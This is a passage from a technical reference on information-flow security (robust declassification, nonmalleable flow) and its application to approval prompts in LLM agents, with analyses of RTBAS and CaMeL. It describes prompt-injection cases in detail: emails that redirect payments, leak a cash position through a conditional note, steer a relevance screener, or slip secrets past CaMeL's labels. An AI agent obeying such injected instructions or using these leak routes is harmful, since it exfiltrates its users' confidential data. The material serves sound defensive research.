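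It takes all four runs to show the fault, which is that the secret alters the effect of the attack. The two runs in the bottom row differ only because Bob chose a different bid, which a bidder is allowed to do. The two runs in the right-hand column also differ, but trusted data may legitimately depend on a secret.

Two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs are enough to refute noninterference. Cecchetti and colleagues explain why robust declassification needs more. An observer can detect that a program has released a secret only by changing the secret and seeing whether the output changes, and must also change the attack to find out whether the attacker controlled the release. If each run came with a reliable list of its releases, two runs would be enough.

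Noninterference is a 2-safety property and NMIF is a 4-safety property. A property is *k*-safety if every violation can be shown with at most *k* runs, each cut off after finitely many steps, and no continuation of those runs can undo it. Cecchetti and colleagues state that no one had previously characterised a *k*-safety security condition with *k* greater than 2. Verification methods designed to compare pairs of runs cannot fully express NMIF.

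### Attacks that waste their chance

The special cases arise because some attackers learn less than they could. For example, a program might use a secret yes-or-no value to select one of two items supplied by the attacker, then declassify the selected item. The attacker does not control whether the release happens or which secret it concerns. An attacker who supplies the items 1 and 2 learns the secret from the output, but one who supplies 1 and 1 sees 1 either way and learns nothing.

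If the definition used the second attack as its baseline, the first would look like a gain, and this harmless program would fail the definition's test. Cecchetti and colleagues call the second attack inept and exclude it from the comparison as an irrelevant input, since the program was meant to release the secret and the attacker merely failed to use it.

The exclusion has to be narrow, or it would hide real faults. It applies when one attack conceals a difference between two secrets that another attack would reveal, while everything both public and trusted stays the same across all four runs. Such an attack can affect only values nested inside the data being downgraded. An attack that influences the outer layer of that data is not excluded, because it could be part of a real exploit.

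Transparent endorsement similarly excludes uninteresting secrets. If a program lets an attacker choose one of several secrets and then endorses the choice, a case in which all the secrets are equal can't be used to judge the attacker's influence.

### Leaks from a program that stalls

NMIFC programs always finish, so the 2017 definition does not need to cover endless loops. Cecchetti extended the conditions to programs that may run forever. One example is a phone app that shows nearby attractions. The phone gives the app the user's exact location and region, and the app may send only the region to its server. Labels can prevent the app from sending the exact location. But malicious code in the app could loop forever at certain locations, and anyone watching the server would learn something about the user's location when no message arrived.

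Forbidding every leak of this kind would break the app, because the app may also stall for innocent reasons. If it stalls because of a poor signal, for instance, that reveals a little about where the user is. Cecchetti's condition, nonmalleable progress leakage, permits a program to reveal some information by whether it keeps going, but the attacker may not control what it reveals, and secrets may not affect the attacker's control over whether it keeps going. His type system marks the points that a program may reveal it has reached, and an algorithm can find suitable points automatically.

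Cecchetti checked all his theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a proof mechanically. He knows of no earlier machine-checked statement of robust declassification or NMIF.

### Matching each real attacker with a weaker one

Kanniwadi and Myers replace the comparison of four runs with a method from cryptography called the real-ideal paradigm. They define a set of real attackers and a set of weaker, ideal attackers. A program *p* is secure if

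for every real attacker *A* there is an ideal attacker *A′* such that ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A′*⟧.

Here ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ is the behaviour of program *p* with attacker *A* running beside it, from every possible starting state. This behaviour includes the program's trusted outputs, which the attacker may try to corrupt, and any information the attacker leaks. If the formula holds, the real attacker's extra powers don't help it against this program.

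Suppose a real attacker can read a variable and leak its value, while the ideal attacker can read nothing. If the variable always holds 42, the ideal attacker can also leak 42, and the two behaviours match. If the variable holds a secret, the ideal attacker cannot produce the right value, and the program fails the security condition.

A real attacker in this framework can read public variables and change untrusted ones while the program runs, and can also maul. Kanniwadi and Myers obtain each security condition by removing some of these powers. A passive attacker changes nothing, an incurious attacker reads nothing from the program, and a nonmauling attacker can change untrusted variables only to values the attacker supplies outright.

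| Condition | Limit on changing data | Limit on reading data |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | passive | incurious |
| Robust declassification | passive | none |
| Transparent endorsement | nonmauling | incurious |
| Nonmalleable information flow | nonmauling | none |

The auction fails the test for NMIF because no nonmauling Bob can match the real one. A Bob who must name his own number could bid 101, which works if Alice bids 100 but fails if she bids 200. The same nonmauling Bob has to succeed from every starting state, which he cannot do without knowing Alice's bid.

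In 2017, NMIF was stricter than either robust declassification or transparent endorsement because it combined their requirements. In the 2026 table, it is the most lenient of the four conditions because its ideal attacker keeps the most power. A passive attacker never mauls, so any program that meets the new definition of robust declassification also meets that of NMIF. The new robust declassification also prohibits the attacker from affecting trusted outputs, which rules out useful endorsement.

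The new definition also classifies some individual programs differently. Suppose someone edits the faulty auction so that it still endorses both bids but always returns 0. The edited program violates NMIF under the 2017 definition, which records every endorsement as an event in the run, because Bob's mauling changes the recorded value. It passes under the new definition because nobody outside can distinguish it from a function that ignores the bids. Kanniwadi and Myers regard this as an improvement because security should depend on what a program does, not on how someone wrote it. However, the program passes only in its current form. If a later edit makes it announce the winner again, the same endorsement becomes exploitable.

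The new definition also does not need to exclude inept attackers. If a real attacker wastes an opportunity, an ideal attacker can waste it in the same way, so the behaviours match.

### Auditing only the downgrades

Programmers who use languages with security labels have long assumed that they can find most security faults by reviewing the lines that declassify or endorse. Kanniwadi and Myers turn this assumption into a theorem. Their ideal attacker is now even weaker and can interact with the program only at downgrades that affect security. It may supply the value of a variable that the program endorses, without mauling, and may read the result when the program declassifies something.

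The theorem states that, for any program that passes the typing rules, every real attack has an equivalent among these restricted attacks. A reviewer therefore needs to check only the endorsements and declassifications. At each endorsement, the reviewer asks what would happen if the attacker chose the value, and at each declassification, whether the attacker is allowed to see the result. The theorem doesn't cover these judgments, so a program can pass the type checker and still release something its owner would rather keep secret.

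The other conditions follow from this one. The restricted attacker never mauls, so every program that passes the rules satisfies NMIF. If such a program has no endorsements that matter to security, the restricted attacker is passive and the program satisfies robust declassification. If it has no declassifications that matter to security, it satisfies transparent endorsement. If it has neither kind of downgrade, it satisfies noninterference.

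The proof constructs a restricted attacker to match each real one. The restricted attacker keeps a private copy of the program's public variables and runs the real attacker's strategy against that copy. Typing rules prevent secrets from affecting public variables except at declassifications, so the restricted attacker can work out most updates alone and read the remaining values as the program declassifies them. At an endorsement, the restricted attacker works out the value the real attacker would have supplied and supplies it. Kanniwadi and Myers then show that the private copy agrees with the real program on all public variables at every step, so the leaks match. They also show that the real program and the one facing the restricted attacker agree on all trusted variables at every step, so the outputs match.

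The whole argument is machine-checked in Rocq, in about 5,000 lines. The theorem also covers systems whose participants distrust each other. In the auction, a dishonest Bob must have a match among restricted attackers with Bob's authority, and likewise for a dishonest Alice. The theorem assumes only that an attacker's authority to read is at least as great as its authority to write, and that no attacker controls the most trusted principal.

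The guarantee has limits that matter for long-running systems. It does not cover what an attacker might learn when a program stalls, the problem that Cecchetti addressed. For the same reason, combining two secure parts may not produce a secure whole. Kanniwadi and Myers also assume that the attacker's powers and the trust between participants stay fixed while the program runs, and they leave programs that make random choices to future work.

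## What the conditions require of an approval

Robust declassification and nonmalleable information flow are conditions on programs, so applying them to an approval requires deciding how to treat the person who gives it. The analysis in this section is this reference's own, except where it cites a source.

The natural choice is to treat the agent, the software around it and the user as one program. Its inputs include the secrets in the folder and the messages in the inbox, and its public output is what the attacker sees. The user's part is a rule for answering yes or no based on what is on the screen and what the user already knows. The tests vary the secrets and the attacker's message but keep this rule fixed, so the results can differ between a careful user and a careless one.

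A user can have full authority to release data and still approve a release at an attacker's prompting. The server that gave out embargoed data to anyone who entered a later date also had full authority to release it. Placing the user outside the system, as the data's owner whose word is final, would make every approved release acceptable by definition, including those prompted by an attacker.

### The four steps of an approval

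An approval has four steps: the system raises a request, the request specifies a flow and a value, the user answers, and the action runs. Untrusted data may be able to change any of these steps.

An agent usually requests approval because its model has proposed a call that a rule would block. If the model has read the inbox, the attacker's message contributed to that proposal. The attacker may therefore cause a request that would not otherwise exist, and may also prevent one by persuading the agent to drop a task before the user hears about it.

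The request then names a flow and a value, such as the supplier's new address and the figure 48,200, and the attacker may have chosen either. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to limit that choice. A model may propose a file path or a time interval, but the proposal stays untrusted until trusted code has put it into a standard form, checked it against a trusted snapshot and issued a release for one field. A well-formed value that falls outside the policy still fails, so the attacker can at most choose among the values that pass.

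The user's answer depends on untrusted data whenever the screen shows any. This is unavoidable if the user is to see the address, but some content is more persuasive than other content. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses a related case, in which a second language model decides whether a software package is the right one to install. An attacker can put the claim that a package is the right one in its name. The remedy there is to let the model that reads untrusted data return only values of fixed types, such as a date or an email address, rather than free text. People can fall for such a name too, and they are probably easier to mislead if the dialog also contains an explanation written by a model that has read the attacker's message.

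Finally, the action that runs may differ from the one the user approved, for instance if the agent looks up the address again after the user answers. *APPA* (2026) avoids this by having an authority, who may be a person, rule on one exact call. The ruling changes no labels and gives no lasting permission. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to a single payload and destination and lets the agent use it only once. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, ties a confirmation to the exact value on the screen and to one tool. It lets the agent reuse the confirmation, so an address that the user confirmed for one email needs no second confirmation for the next.

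*Agent libOS* checks actions as they leave the system and explicitly does not claim to stop untrusted data from redirecting the agent. The user of such a system can be sure that the message they approved is the one sent, but not that the assistant would have proposed it without an attacker's influence.

### Two balances and two messages

The four-run test for robust declassification shows whether this matters in the supplier case. The test needs two secrets and two attacks. The secrets are two possible balances, 48,200 and 51,900 euros. In the harmless attack, the attacker's message only thanks the company for its business. The assistant asks to send the balance to the supplier's address on file, and the user agrees. In the injected attack, the message gives a new address for balances, and the assistant asks to send the balance there. The attacker can read only what arrives at the new address.

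The table shows what the attacker sees. The two columns for the injected message describe different users, and each column forms a four-run test when paired with the harmless column.

| Balance | Harmless message | Injected message, user approves | Injected message, user refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,200 | nothing | 48,200 | nothing |
| 51,900 | nothing | 51,900 | nothing |
| Can the attacker tell the balances apart? | no | yes | no |

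If the user approves, the attacker can distinguish the two balances with the injected message but not with the harmless one, so the system fails the test. If the user always refuses the injected request, the attacker learns nothing from either message, and the system passes.

The assistant behaves identically for both users, so the result depends on both the assistant and the user. A vendor cannot claim that an agent alone is robust if the claim depends on how people respond to its dialogs. To claim robustness for every possible user, including one who always says yes, the vendor has to ensure that an attacker's message cannot trigger a harmful approval request.

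A user who refuses nineteen times out of twenty also fails. If the user's answer could go either way, one can compare sets of possible outcomes, as qualified robustness does. After the injected message, the attacker might see nothing or 48,200 in one case, and nothing or 51,900 in the other. These sets differ, while the harmless message always leads to the same outcome. The condition doesn't depend on how often the user slips, so it can't show that a clearer dialog has made slips less common.

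The harmless message belongs in the comparison. Cecchetti and colleagues exclude an attack as inept only if it wastes a release that happens anyway, and here the attacker gets no release without the injected message.

The result also depends on how the labels define the attacker. With only four labels, a single adversary represents every outsider, including the supplier. That adversary receives the balance under either message, so redirecting the balance to another outsider reveals nothing new, and the system passes even if the user approves. The four labels are still enough to detect a request to include the cash position, which no outsider receives under the harmless message. Detecting the redirected balance requires labels that distinguish between outsiders, such as reader lists.

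### How much an email may influence a request

The supplier's email is untrusted too, but the user wants the assistant to act on it. The conditions on an approval can be read in at least three ways, which differ in how much influence they allow such an email.

Under a strict reading, the set of requests must not depend on untrusted data. The assistant asks about the same values and recipients whatever is in the inbox. This protects every user, even one who approves everything without reading it. The assistant could draw up its requests before it opens the inbox, and the user would then judge them before any outsider could influence them. In the supplier case, it would ask to send the balance to the address on file, and the attacker's message would not change that request.

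The drawback is that the assistant can never ask about something it learned from an email. If the supplier has really moved, the assistant cannot propose the new address. If the user says "send them whatever figure they're asking for", it cannot propose any figure. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that could never act on what it recalls from untrusted memory could not do some legitimate tasks.

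A trusted-user reading lets untrusted data affect the requests, as long as the user decides from trusted knowledge only. In effect, the user has a list of acceptable releases that no email can add to. The attacker may influence which request comes up, but the user refuses a request to send the balance to an unknown address because it is not on the list. Most people probably expect an approval step to work this way, and it lets the assistant follow up on what the supplier wrote.

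But the user may not know enough to check the request. Few people remember a supplier's account number, and comparing it with the email on the screen doesn't help if the attacker wrote that email. The proofs in *PerMIT* assume that whatever the user types or confirms is trusted.

A list with more than one item for the same outsider also causes a problem. Suppose the user would let the supplier have either the balance or the order history, and the supplier is dishonest. The supplier can choose which secret the system releases by emailing a request for one or the other. The system fails the four-run test for the same reason as the program that lets a customer choose between two pieces of information. The user may not mind, but the guarantee is no longer robust declassification.

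Even a well-informed user who checks every word can miss a leak. Suppose the injected message contains an instruction to propose a short thank-you note to the attacker's address if the company's cash position is below 100,000 euros, and otherwise to do nothing. The assistant has read the folder and follows the instruction. If it proposes the note, the user sees no figures in it and approves. The attacker can then learn whether the cash position is below 100,000 euros from whether the note arrives, even though its text contains no secret. To refuse the note for the right reason, the user would have to know why the assistant proposed it.

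Under the remaining option, an endorsed-request reading, untrusted data may affect the request only after the system has explicitly endorsed that data. This follows qualified robustness, which lets an outsider influence a release only through an endorsed value. Once the system has endorsed "balance" as the figure the supplier asked for, the rest of the email must not have any further effect, for example by supplying the wording of the dialog.

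This reading suits tasks in which the agent must act on what a document says. Garby and colleagues discuss the instruction to pay the bill named in a file. A user who gives this instruction decides, before the agent reads anything untrusted, to let the file determine which account is paid. The endorsement records that decision, so no later approval has to assume that the user knows the account number.

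An assistant can pass the test for qualified robustness and still let an attacker get the balance. Suppose the assistant always takes the reply address from the inbox, endorses it and sends the balance there. Qualified robustness treats the endorsed address as arbitrary, so whichever message is in the inbox, the attacker might see nothing or 48,200 with one balance, and nothing or 51,900 with the other. Since the two balances are distinguishable under both messages, neither message reveals a difference that the other hides, and the assistant passes.

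Under the definition, endorsing the address counts as deciding to let an outsider choose it. If that decision was a mistake, applying the definition will not reveal it. The result is better if the assistant endorses the address and then sends the balance only if the address is on the company's own supplier list. The attacker then sees nothing under either message. This protection comes from checking the list, which someone has to think to do.

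| Task | Strict | Trusted-user | Endorsed-request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the balance to the address on file | possible | possible | possible |
| Send whichever figure the supplier's email asks for | impossible | possible if the user knows what the supplier may have | possible, within the figures that the system will endorse |
| Pay the bill named in this file | impossible | possible if the user knows the right account | possible, to whatever account the file names |

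Of the three readings, only the strict one gives robust declassification without relying on the user or on someone's choice of what to endorse. It is also the least practical for an office assistant to apply everywhere. A system could reasonably use it for releases of sensitive data and endorse requests in other cases.

### When a broken rule raises the request

Many designs ask for approval only after a call has broken a rule. This spares the user needless questions, but it puts the release in an awkward place. In outline, the program is:

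if the recipient may not read the balance, then: if the user says yes, declassify the balance and send it.

Suppose the recipient's address came from the attacker's message. The outer test then depends on an untrusted value, so the pc label inside the branch is untrusted. The user's answer may be trusted, but joining a trusted label with an untrusted one gives an untrusted one, so the pc label stays untrusted even after the user says "yes".

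DECL, the 2017 typing rule for declassification, requires that the pc label may flow to the data's new label. The balance is trusted, and DECL doesn't allow a declassification to change that, so the requirement becomes

untrusted ⊑ trusted,

which is false. A programmer might try to get round this by first relabelling the balance as untrusted, since labels may always move upwards. The pc label may then flow to the new label, but the premise with the view fails. The view of untrusted is public, so that premise becomes

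secret ⊑ public ⊔ public,

which is also false. The compiler rejects the declassification either way.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the user typed the recipient's address but the assistant read the folder before proposing the email, the pc label is trusted and secret. The proposal might then depend on the balance. If the assistant wrote only to suppliers who were owed a large sum, for example, the arrival of the email would reveal something about the balance. The user's answer could reveal it too, if the user looks at the balance before deciding. DECL also rejects these cases, because a secret pc label may not flow to a public one. The decision to ask has to come from a public and trusted context, such as the one the assistant is in before it opens anything.

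*APPA* also sends a call to an authority when the call fails a requirement for release. Each ruling applies only to a single call, which reduces the damage from a bad ruling. But if an untrusted value caused the failure, the authority still rules inside a branch that the attacker chose.

A designer can repair the program by moving the question out of the branch, so that the assistant asks regardless of whether a rule has broken. This returns to the strict reading. The designer can instead have the program endorse the recipient's address before testing it, which makes the test trusted and corresponds to the endorsed-request reading. The endorsement has to happen under a trusted pc label, so the plan to endorse a reply address must exist before the assistant reads the email containing that address.

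The typing rules have no equivalent of the trusted-user reading. If the user always refuses the injected request, the system passes the four-run test, but the compiler would still reject the program because the rules do not consider how the user decides. The rules are stricter than the definition here, as they were for the program that adds an untrusted number to a secret.

### A summary of a secret file and an attacker's message

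So far, the value to be released has been a figure taken directly from the folder, but an assistant is more likely to propose releasing a whole draft. If its model wrote the draft after reading both the folder and the attacker's message, the draft is both secret and untrusted.

No approval can release such a draft under the 2017 rules. It cannot be declassified because the attacker may have influenced its contents. It also cannot be endorsed first, because transparent endorsement forbids endorsing data that the attacker may have influenced but cannot read. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)* (2025) states the requirement more simply, as a rule that data must be at least as trusted as it is secret before a program may downgrade it. The draft fails this requirement because it is as secret as the ledger but only as trusted as the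 attacker's message.

This seems harsh, since the user can read the draft and may find nothing wrong with it, but reader lists make it somewhat less so. Suppose only the user may read the draft, and its possible writers are the company's staff and the attacker. If the user approves sending it to the supplier, the supplier is the only new reader. The supplier is not a possible writer, so no possible writer gains access, and the draft passes the 2006 check for systems with several parties. Sending it to the attacker's address would fail, because the attacker is a possible writer and would gain access.

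The check assumes that the supplier doesn't pass the draft to the attacker. It also covers only the declassification. If the system requires trusted arguments for sending an email, as many systems do, it must also endorse the draft, and transparent endorsement still blocks that.

A user could bypass these requirements by retyping the draft, since systems usually treat what the user types as trusted. This would change the label on the text without changing its words. Retyping is therefore an endorsement in effect, and it is only as reliable as the user's reading of the text.

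A better way is to assemble the reply from parts that the system can downgrade separately. The balance, which comes from the folder, is trusted and secret, so the system may declassify it under a public, trusted pc label. The surrounding sentences can come from a template, or from a model that has read only the user's request. The user then approves the release of one figure to one recipient, and no sentence in the email has passed through a model that read the attacker's message.

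### Prompt injection as mauling

The draft is dangerous because the attacker can shape it without seeing the folder, much as Bob added 1 to Alice's sealed bid. Kanniwadi and Myers model such mauling as a transformation that the attacker supplies. A message instructing the assistant to add the cash position after the balance is such a transformation, written in English. The attacker doesn't know the cash position, but the model can read it and carries out the transformation for the attacker.

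The four runs for transparent endorsement confirm this. Suppose the system endorses the finished draft. In one attack, the message contains the complete sentence "Our cash position is 90,000 euros." In the other, it contains an instruction for the assistant to state the cash position.

| Cash position | The attacker supplies the sentence | The attacker gives the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | "90,000" | "90,000" |
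| 120,000 | "90,000" | "120,000" |

The two attacks produce the same endorsed text when the cash position is 90,000 but different text when it is 120,000. The secret has changed what the attacker can do to trusted data, so the system violates transparent endorsement.

The 2026 definition leads to the same conclusion. An attacker who cannot maul can still write a figure into the message, but the figure will be right only by luck. The thank-you note also counts as mauling, although no secret appears in its text, because the attacker's transformation turned the cash position into a decision about whether to propose a note.

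Mauling can happen only if one model reads both the attacker's words and the secret. A model that reads only the attacker's message may follow its instructions, but it has no secret to transform, so its output is untrusted and public. The attacker could have written that output directly, and transparent endorsement allows the system to endorse it. For instance, if a model reads only the supplier's email and returns the word "balance", the system may endorse that word, look up the balance and ask the user whether to send it to the address on file.

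## Early 2025: RTBAS and CaMeL

RTBAS and CaMeL, two designs from early 2025, use labels so that an agent doesn't have to ask the user before every action. In RTBAS, the model that plans also reads outside text, and the software estimates which parts of the conversation each tool call depends on. In CaMeL, a privileged model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside text. An attacker's message can therefore affect approval requests much more in RTBAS than in CaMeL.

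### How RTBAS decides when to ask

In *RTBAS* (Robust Tool-Based Agent System), Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to products such as OpenAI's GPTs, customised chatbots that made the user confirm every tool call. This risks confirmation fatigue and may lead people to stop using the product. RTBAS asks for confirmation only when it cannot tell from the labels that a call is safe.

Simply labelling the whole conversation would not achieve this, because label creep would soon make every consequential call trigger a request. But a call usually depends on only part of the conversation, and language models cope well when irrelevant parts are missing. RTBAS uses both facts. It divides the conversation into regions, with labels supplied by the developer, and does the following before each call:

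1. A *screener* picks out the regions that the next call depends on.
2. The software joins the labels of those regions.
3. It hides every region whose label may not flow to that join.
4. The model proposes a tool call from what is left.
5. The software compares the join with the tool's policy. If the policy allows the call, it runs without a question. If not, the user decides, and the agent skips the call if the user refuses.

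Suppose the assistant has read the inbox, and the user then asks it to add a meeting to the calendar. If the screener picks only the user's request, the join is trusted and public. RTBAS hides the emails, and the assistant adds the meeting without asking the user to approve it. The result of any call carries the join as well as the tool's own label, so later steps inherit the restrictions.

### The two screeners

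One screener is a second language model used as a judge. It receives the conversation with each region marked off and lists the regions that matter for the next step. Zhong and colleagues put its instructions before and after the conversation and restrict its output to a fixed format.

The other screener uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder a model's output would be to predict without a given piece of the input. Commercial models don't expose the internals needed to calculate these scores, so a small open model calculates them instead. In one trial, 74% to 86% of the scores for unrelated text were below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For text that a call did depend on, 14% of the scores were below 0.2 when GPT-4o made the call, and 44% were when Claude made it.

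The screener summarises each region's scores and passes the summary to a small neural network, which classifies the region as relevant or irrelevant. The network was right 81% of the time on test data. This method needs an output to analyse, so the agent's model first drafts its next step from the whole conversation. RTBAS then hides the irrelevant regions, and the model writes the step again.

### What the RTBAS tests measured

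Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted prompt injections. In 629 test cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that would have broken its policy. Under attack, it completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent when using the judge and 3% fewer when using attention scores. Without attacks, it completed 10% and 7.4% fewer, respectively. In one case, the benchmark had placed a possible injection in text labelled as the user's own, so RTBAS did not track it.

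These tests involved no user. Whenever RTBAS would have asked for confirmation, it skipped the tool call, as if the user had refused. A user who refuses every request is safe under almost any design, so the security result does not show what would happen if users approved some requests. Approvals would also probably have let RTBAS complete more tasks. In the messaging tasks, which often involve reading a website and acting on it, RTBAS completed only 22% with the judge and 33% with attention scores.

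A second test did measure how often RTBAS asks the user. It used 37 cases of shopping, payments and flight booking in which the agent might disclose private data. Asking before every call led to a needless request in 11 cases. The judge reduced this to 3 and attention scores to 6, but each screener also failed to ask in 4 cases where it should have. RTBAS is designed to hide private data that the screener leaves out, so such an error usually makes the task fail. When the user refused every request, the agent completed 40% of the tasks with the judge and 43% with attention scores. When the user approved every request, it completed 83% with the judge and 75% with attention scores.

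### Can an attacker influence the screener?

Both screeners depend on text that an attacker may have written. The judge reads that text directly, and the attention scores depend on a draft written by a model that has read it. Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. If the screener leaves out the attacker's message and RTBAS hides it, the model cannot obey it. If the screener includes the message, the join becomes untrusted, and a consequential call needs the user's approval.

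This limits what the attacker can do without the user's approval. But in the supplier case, the reply depends on both an outside email and a secret balance, so the join of their labels is untrusted and secret. With only four labels, everything may flow to that join, so RTBAS hides nothing from the model. The model reads the attacker's message even if the screener correctly marked it irrelevant. It may then propose sending the balance to the attacker's address, and RTBAS asks the user to approve it.

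With more detailed labels that listed each region's sources, RTBAS could hide the attacker's message while showing the supplier's email. But the attacker is posing as the supplier's accounts department, so the screener may well classify both messages as relevant.

An attacker could also make an irrelevant message look relevant, so that a harmless call triggers an approval request. Enough of these requests would bring back the fatigue that RTBAS was meant to prevent.

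A more serious problem is that the screener reads secrets as well as the attacker's text. Suppose the attacker's message tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's website, and tells the screener to treat the message as relevant only if the company's cash position is below 100,000 euros. The screener has read the finance folder, so it can follow this instruction.

If cash is low, the judge selects the message, and the join is untrusted and public. RTBAS hides the folder, and the model proposes opening the page. If the policy lets untrusted data determine which page to open, the agent opens it without asking the user. If cash is high, the judge leaves the message out, RTBAS hides it, and the agent never visits the page. The attacker can tell from the website's log which case occurred.

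The call's label is public even though a secret determined whether the call happened. This implicit flow arises because the join leaves out the text the screener read to make its choice. Including that text would close the leak, but the text is the whole conversation, so label creep would return. The judge might ignore the instruction, but the argument that screener mistakes are harmless was supposed to hold whatever the screener does. AgentDojo does not test this attack because its injections target the agent's tools.

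RTBAS therefore fails the strict reading, under which untrusted data may not affect requests at all. It also fails the endorsed-request reading, because it does not limit an email's influence to values the system has endorsed. Under the trusted-user reading, a well-informed user can refuse a bad request, but only if RTBAS asks for approval, which it never does in the cash example.

The label shown with a request may also mislead the user. Zhong and colleagues suggest using it to show which kinds of private data a call would disclose, since someone may be happy to give an airline a card number but not a social security number. In their tests, the label listed exactly the right kinds of data for about 57% of calls with one screener and 70% with the other.

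### CaMeL's plan and its labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any emails or files. An interpreter then runs the program. When the program needs information from outside text, it passes the text to the quarantined model and gets back a value.

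For the supplier request, the program might look like this in outline:

```
emails  = search_inbox("supplier")
address = quarantined_model("Find the reply address", emails)
balance = read_balance("finance folder", "supplier")
send_email(to=address, body="We owe you " + balance)
```

The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and joins these lists when the program combines values. If the search finds both the supplier's email and the attacker's message, the labels are:

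| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| emails | the supplier, the attacker | the user |
| address | the supplier, the attacker | the user |
| balance | the finance folder | company staff |
| body of the reply | the user's request, the finance folder | company staff |

The interpreter checks each tool's policy before a call. Garby and colleagues use a simplified version of CaMeL's policies for a banking agent. The policy for the agent's payment tool requires that the recipient be trusted and be permitted to read the amount, subject and date. A similar policy for email would check that the recipient's address is trusted and that the recipient may read the body.

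The reply fails both checks because the address came from outside email and only staff may read the balance. It would fail even if the quarantined model returned the honest supplier's address, so the policy doesn't distinguish the reply the user wants from the one the attacker wants.

The assistant can stop here or ask the user whether to send the email anyway. If it asks, the attacker may have chosen the address shown to the user, as in RTBAS.

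### What an attacker can change in a CaMeL plan

The plan nevertheless rules out many attacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The privileged model fixes the calls in the program, their order, and the conditions under which they run. Untrusted data can still supply the arguments of a call and the values that decide which branch the program takes.

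The difference is clear from three instructions that the attacker could put in the message:

| Attacker's instruction | RTBAS | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Send the balance to a new address | the user may see a request with the attacker's address | the same |
| Add the cash position to the reply | the user may see a request to send a draft that includes it | the program never reads the cash position |
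| Send a thank-you note only if cash is low | the user may see a request that looks harmless | the program has no step that sends a note |

A careful user is most likely to miss the last two attacks, because a figure is easy to overlook in a long draft and the note contains no figure. CaMeL prevents both attacks without relying on the user.

A less specific user request gives the attacker more influence. Suppose the user says, "If they dispute the balance, send them the order history as well." The program now branches on whether the quarantined model finds a dispute. The attacker can claim that there is one, and the program then tries to send the order history. That call fails its own policy check, so the assistant asks the user to approve it. The attacker has caused this approval request to appear without writing the step that sends the order history.

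The quarantined model can also maul a secret if one call gives it both the secret and the attacker's text. Given the request "send them whatever figure they're asking for", the privileged model might pass the emails and the whole finance folder to the quarantined model in one call. The attacker could then ask for the cash position, and the result would be both secret and untrusted. The 2017 rules forbid releasing such a result, even with approval. A safer program would show the quarantined model only the emails.

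For some requests, the plan provides little protection. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's privileged model planned before reading the file, as required, but wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools were called.

### CaMeL with and without its policies

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. They first sorted the 144 pairs of a task and an attack by whether the plan should stop the attack without any policy. It should in 97 pairs, about two-thirds, because the attack needed a tool call or file that would not appear in a program written for the task. In the other 47, the program could contain everything the attack needed.

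The reruns used two language models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Each made 48 attempts at the tasks without attacks. The table excludes the attacked runs that did not finish.

| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

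The policies stopped the few attacks that otherwise succeeded, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Two of the five successful attacks exploited the loop that followed a file's instructions. The benchmark provides little evidence about attacks designed to change one argument of an otherwise correct plan, since few of its attacks succeeded even without policies.

Garby and colleagues also discuss the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers consider this outside their threat model, because the user asked the agent to follow the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text-matching test counted this as a successful attack.

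Many of the lost tasks require a flow that a secure policy would refuse. Garby and colleagues note that the developers of TypeGuard, another agent system with label policies, saw a similar drop in completed tasks and suggested asking the user to confirm such flows. With CaMeL, the user would have to confirm flows in many ordinary tasks, including replies like the one to the supplier. The safety of those tasks would then depend on what an attacker could put into the confirmation requests.

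### Two leaks in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's policies work only if the labels are right, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to escape them. The first concerns branches that the program does not take. CaMeL correctly blocks an email sent directly inside a branch that tests a secret balance. But a program can pass the same information through variables:

- It starts with two public flags, both true.
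- If the balance is above a threshold, it sets the first flag to false.
- If the first flag is still true, it sets the second flag to false.
- If the second flag is still true, it emails an outsider.

When the balance is high, the program changes the first flag, and CaMeL labels that flag secret. The program then skips the step that would change the second flag, so that flag stays public. The final test therefore looks harmless, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, the second flag becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider can tell whether the balance is high or low, even though both runs pass CaMeL's checks.

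The second leak comes from the way CaMeL retries a failed program. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one bit. Many security guarantees tolerate a one-bit leak. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels, and each new attempt starts with a clean label. An attacker who can influence the attempts could learn the whole secret one bit at a time.

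The loop also weakens the claim that the plan comes only from the user's request. When an attempt fails, the privileged model receives the error messages, which may depend on outside text or secrets. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues also noticed a fault that affects integrity. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a string template, CaMeL's interpreter treats the value as trusted, which in effect endorses it without anyone's approval.

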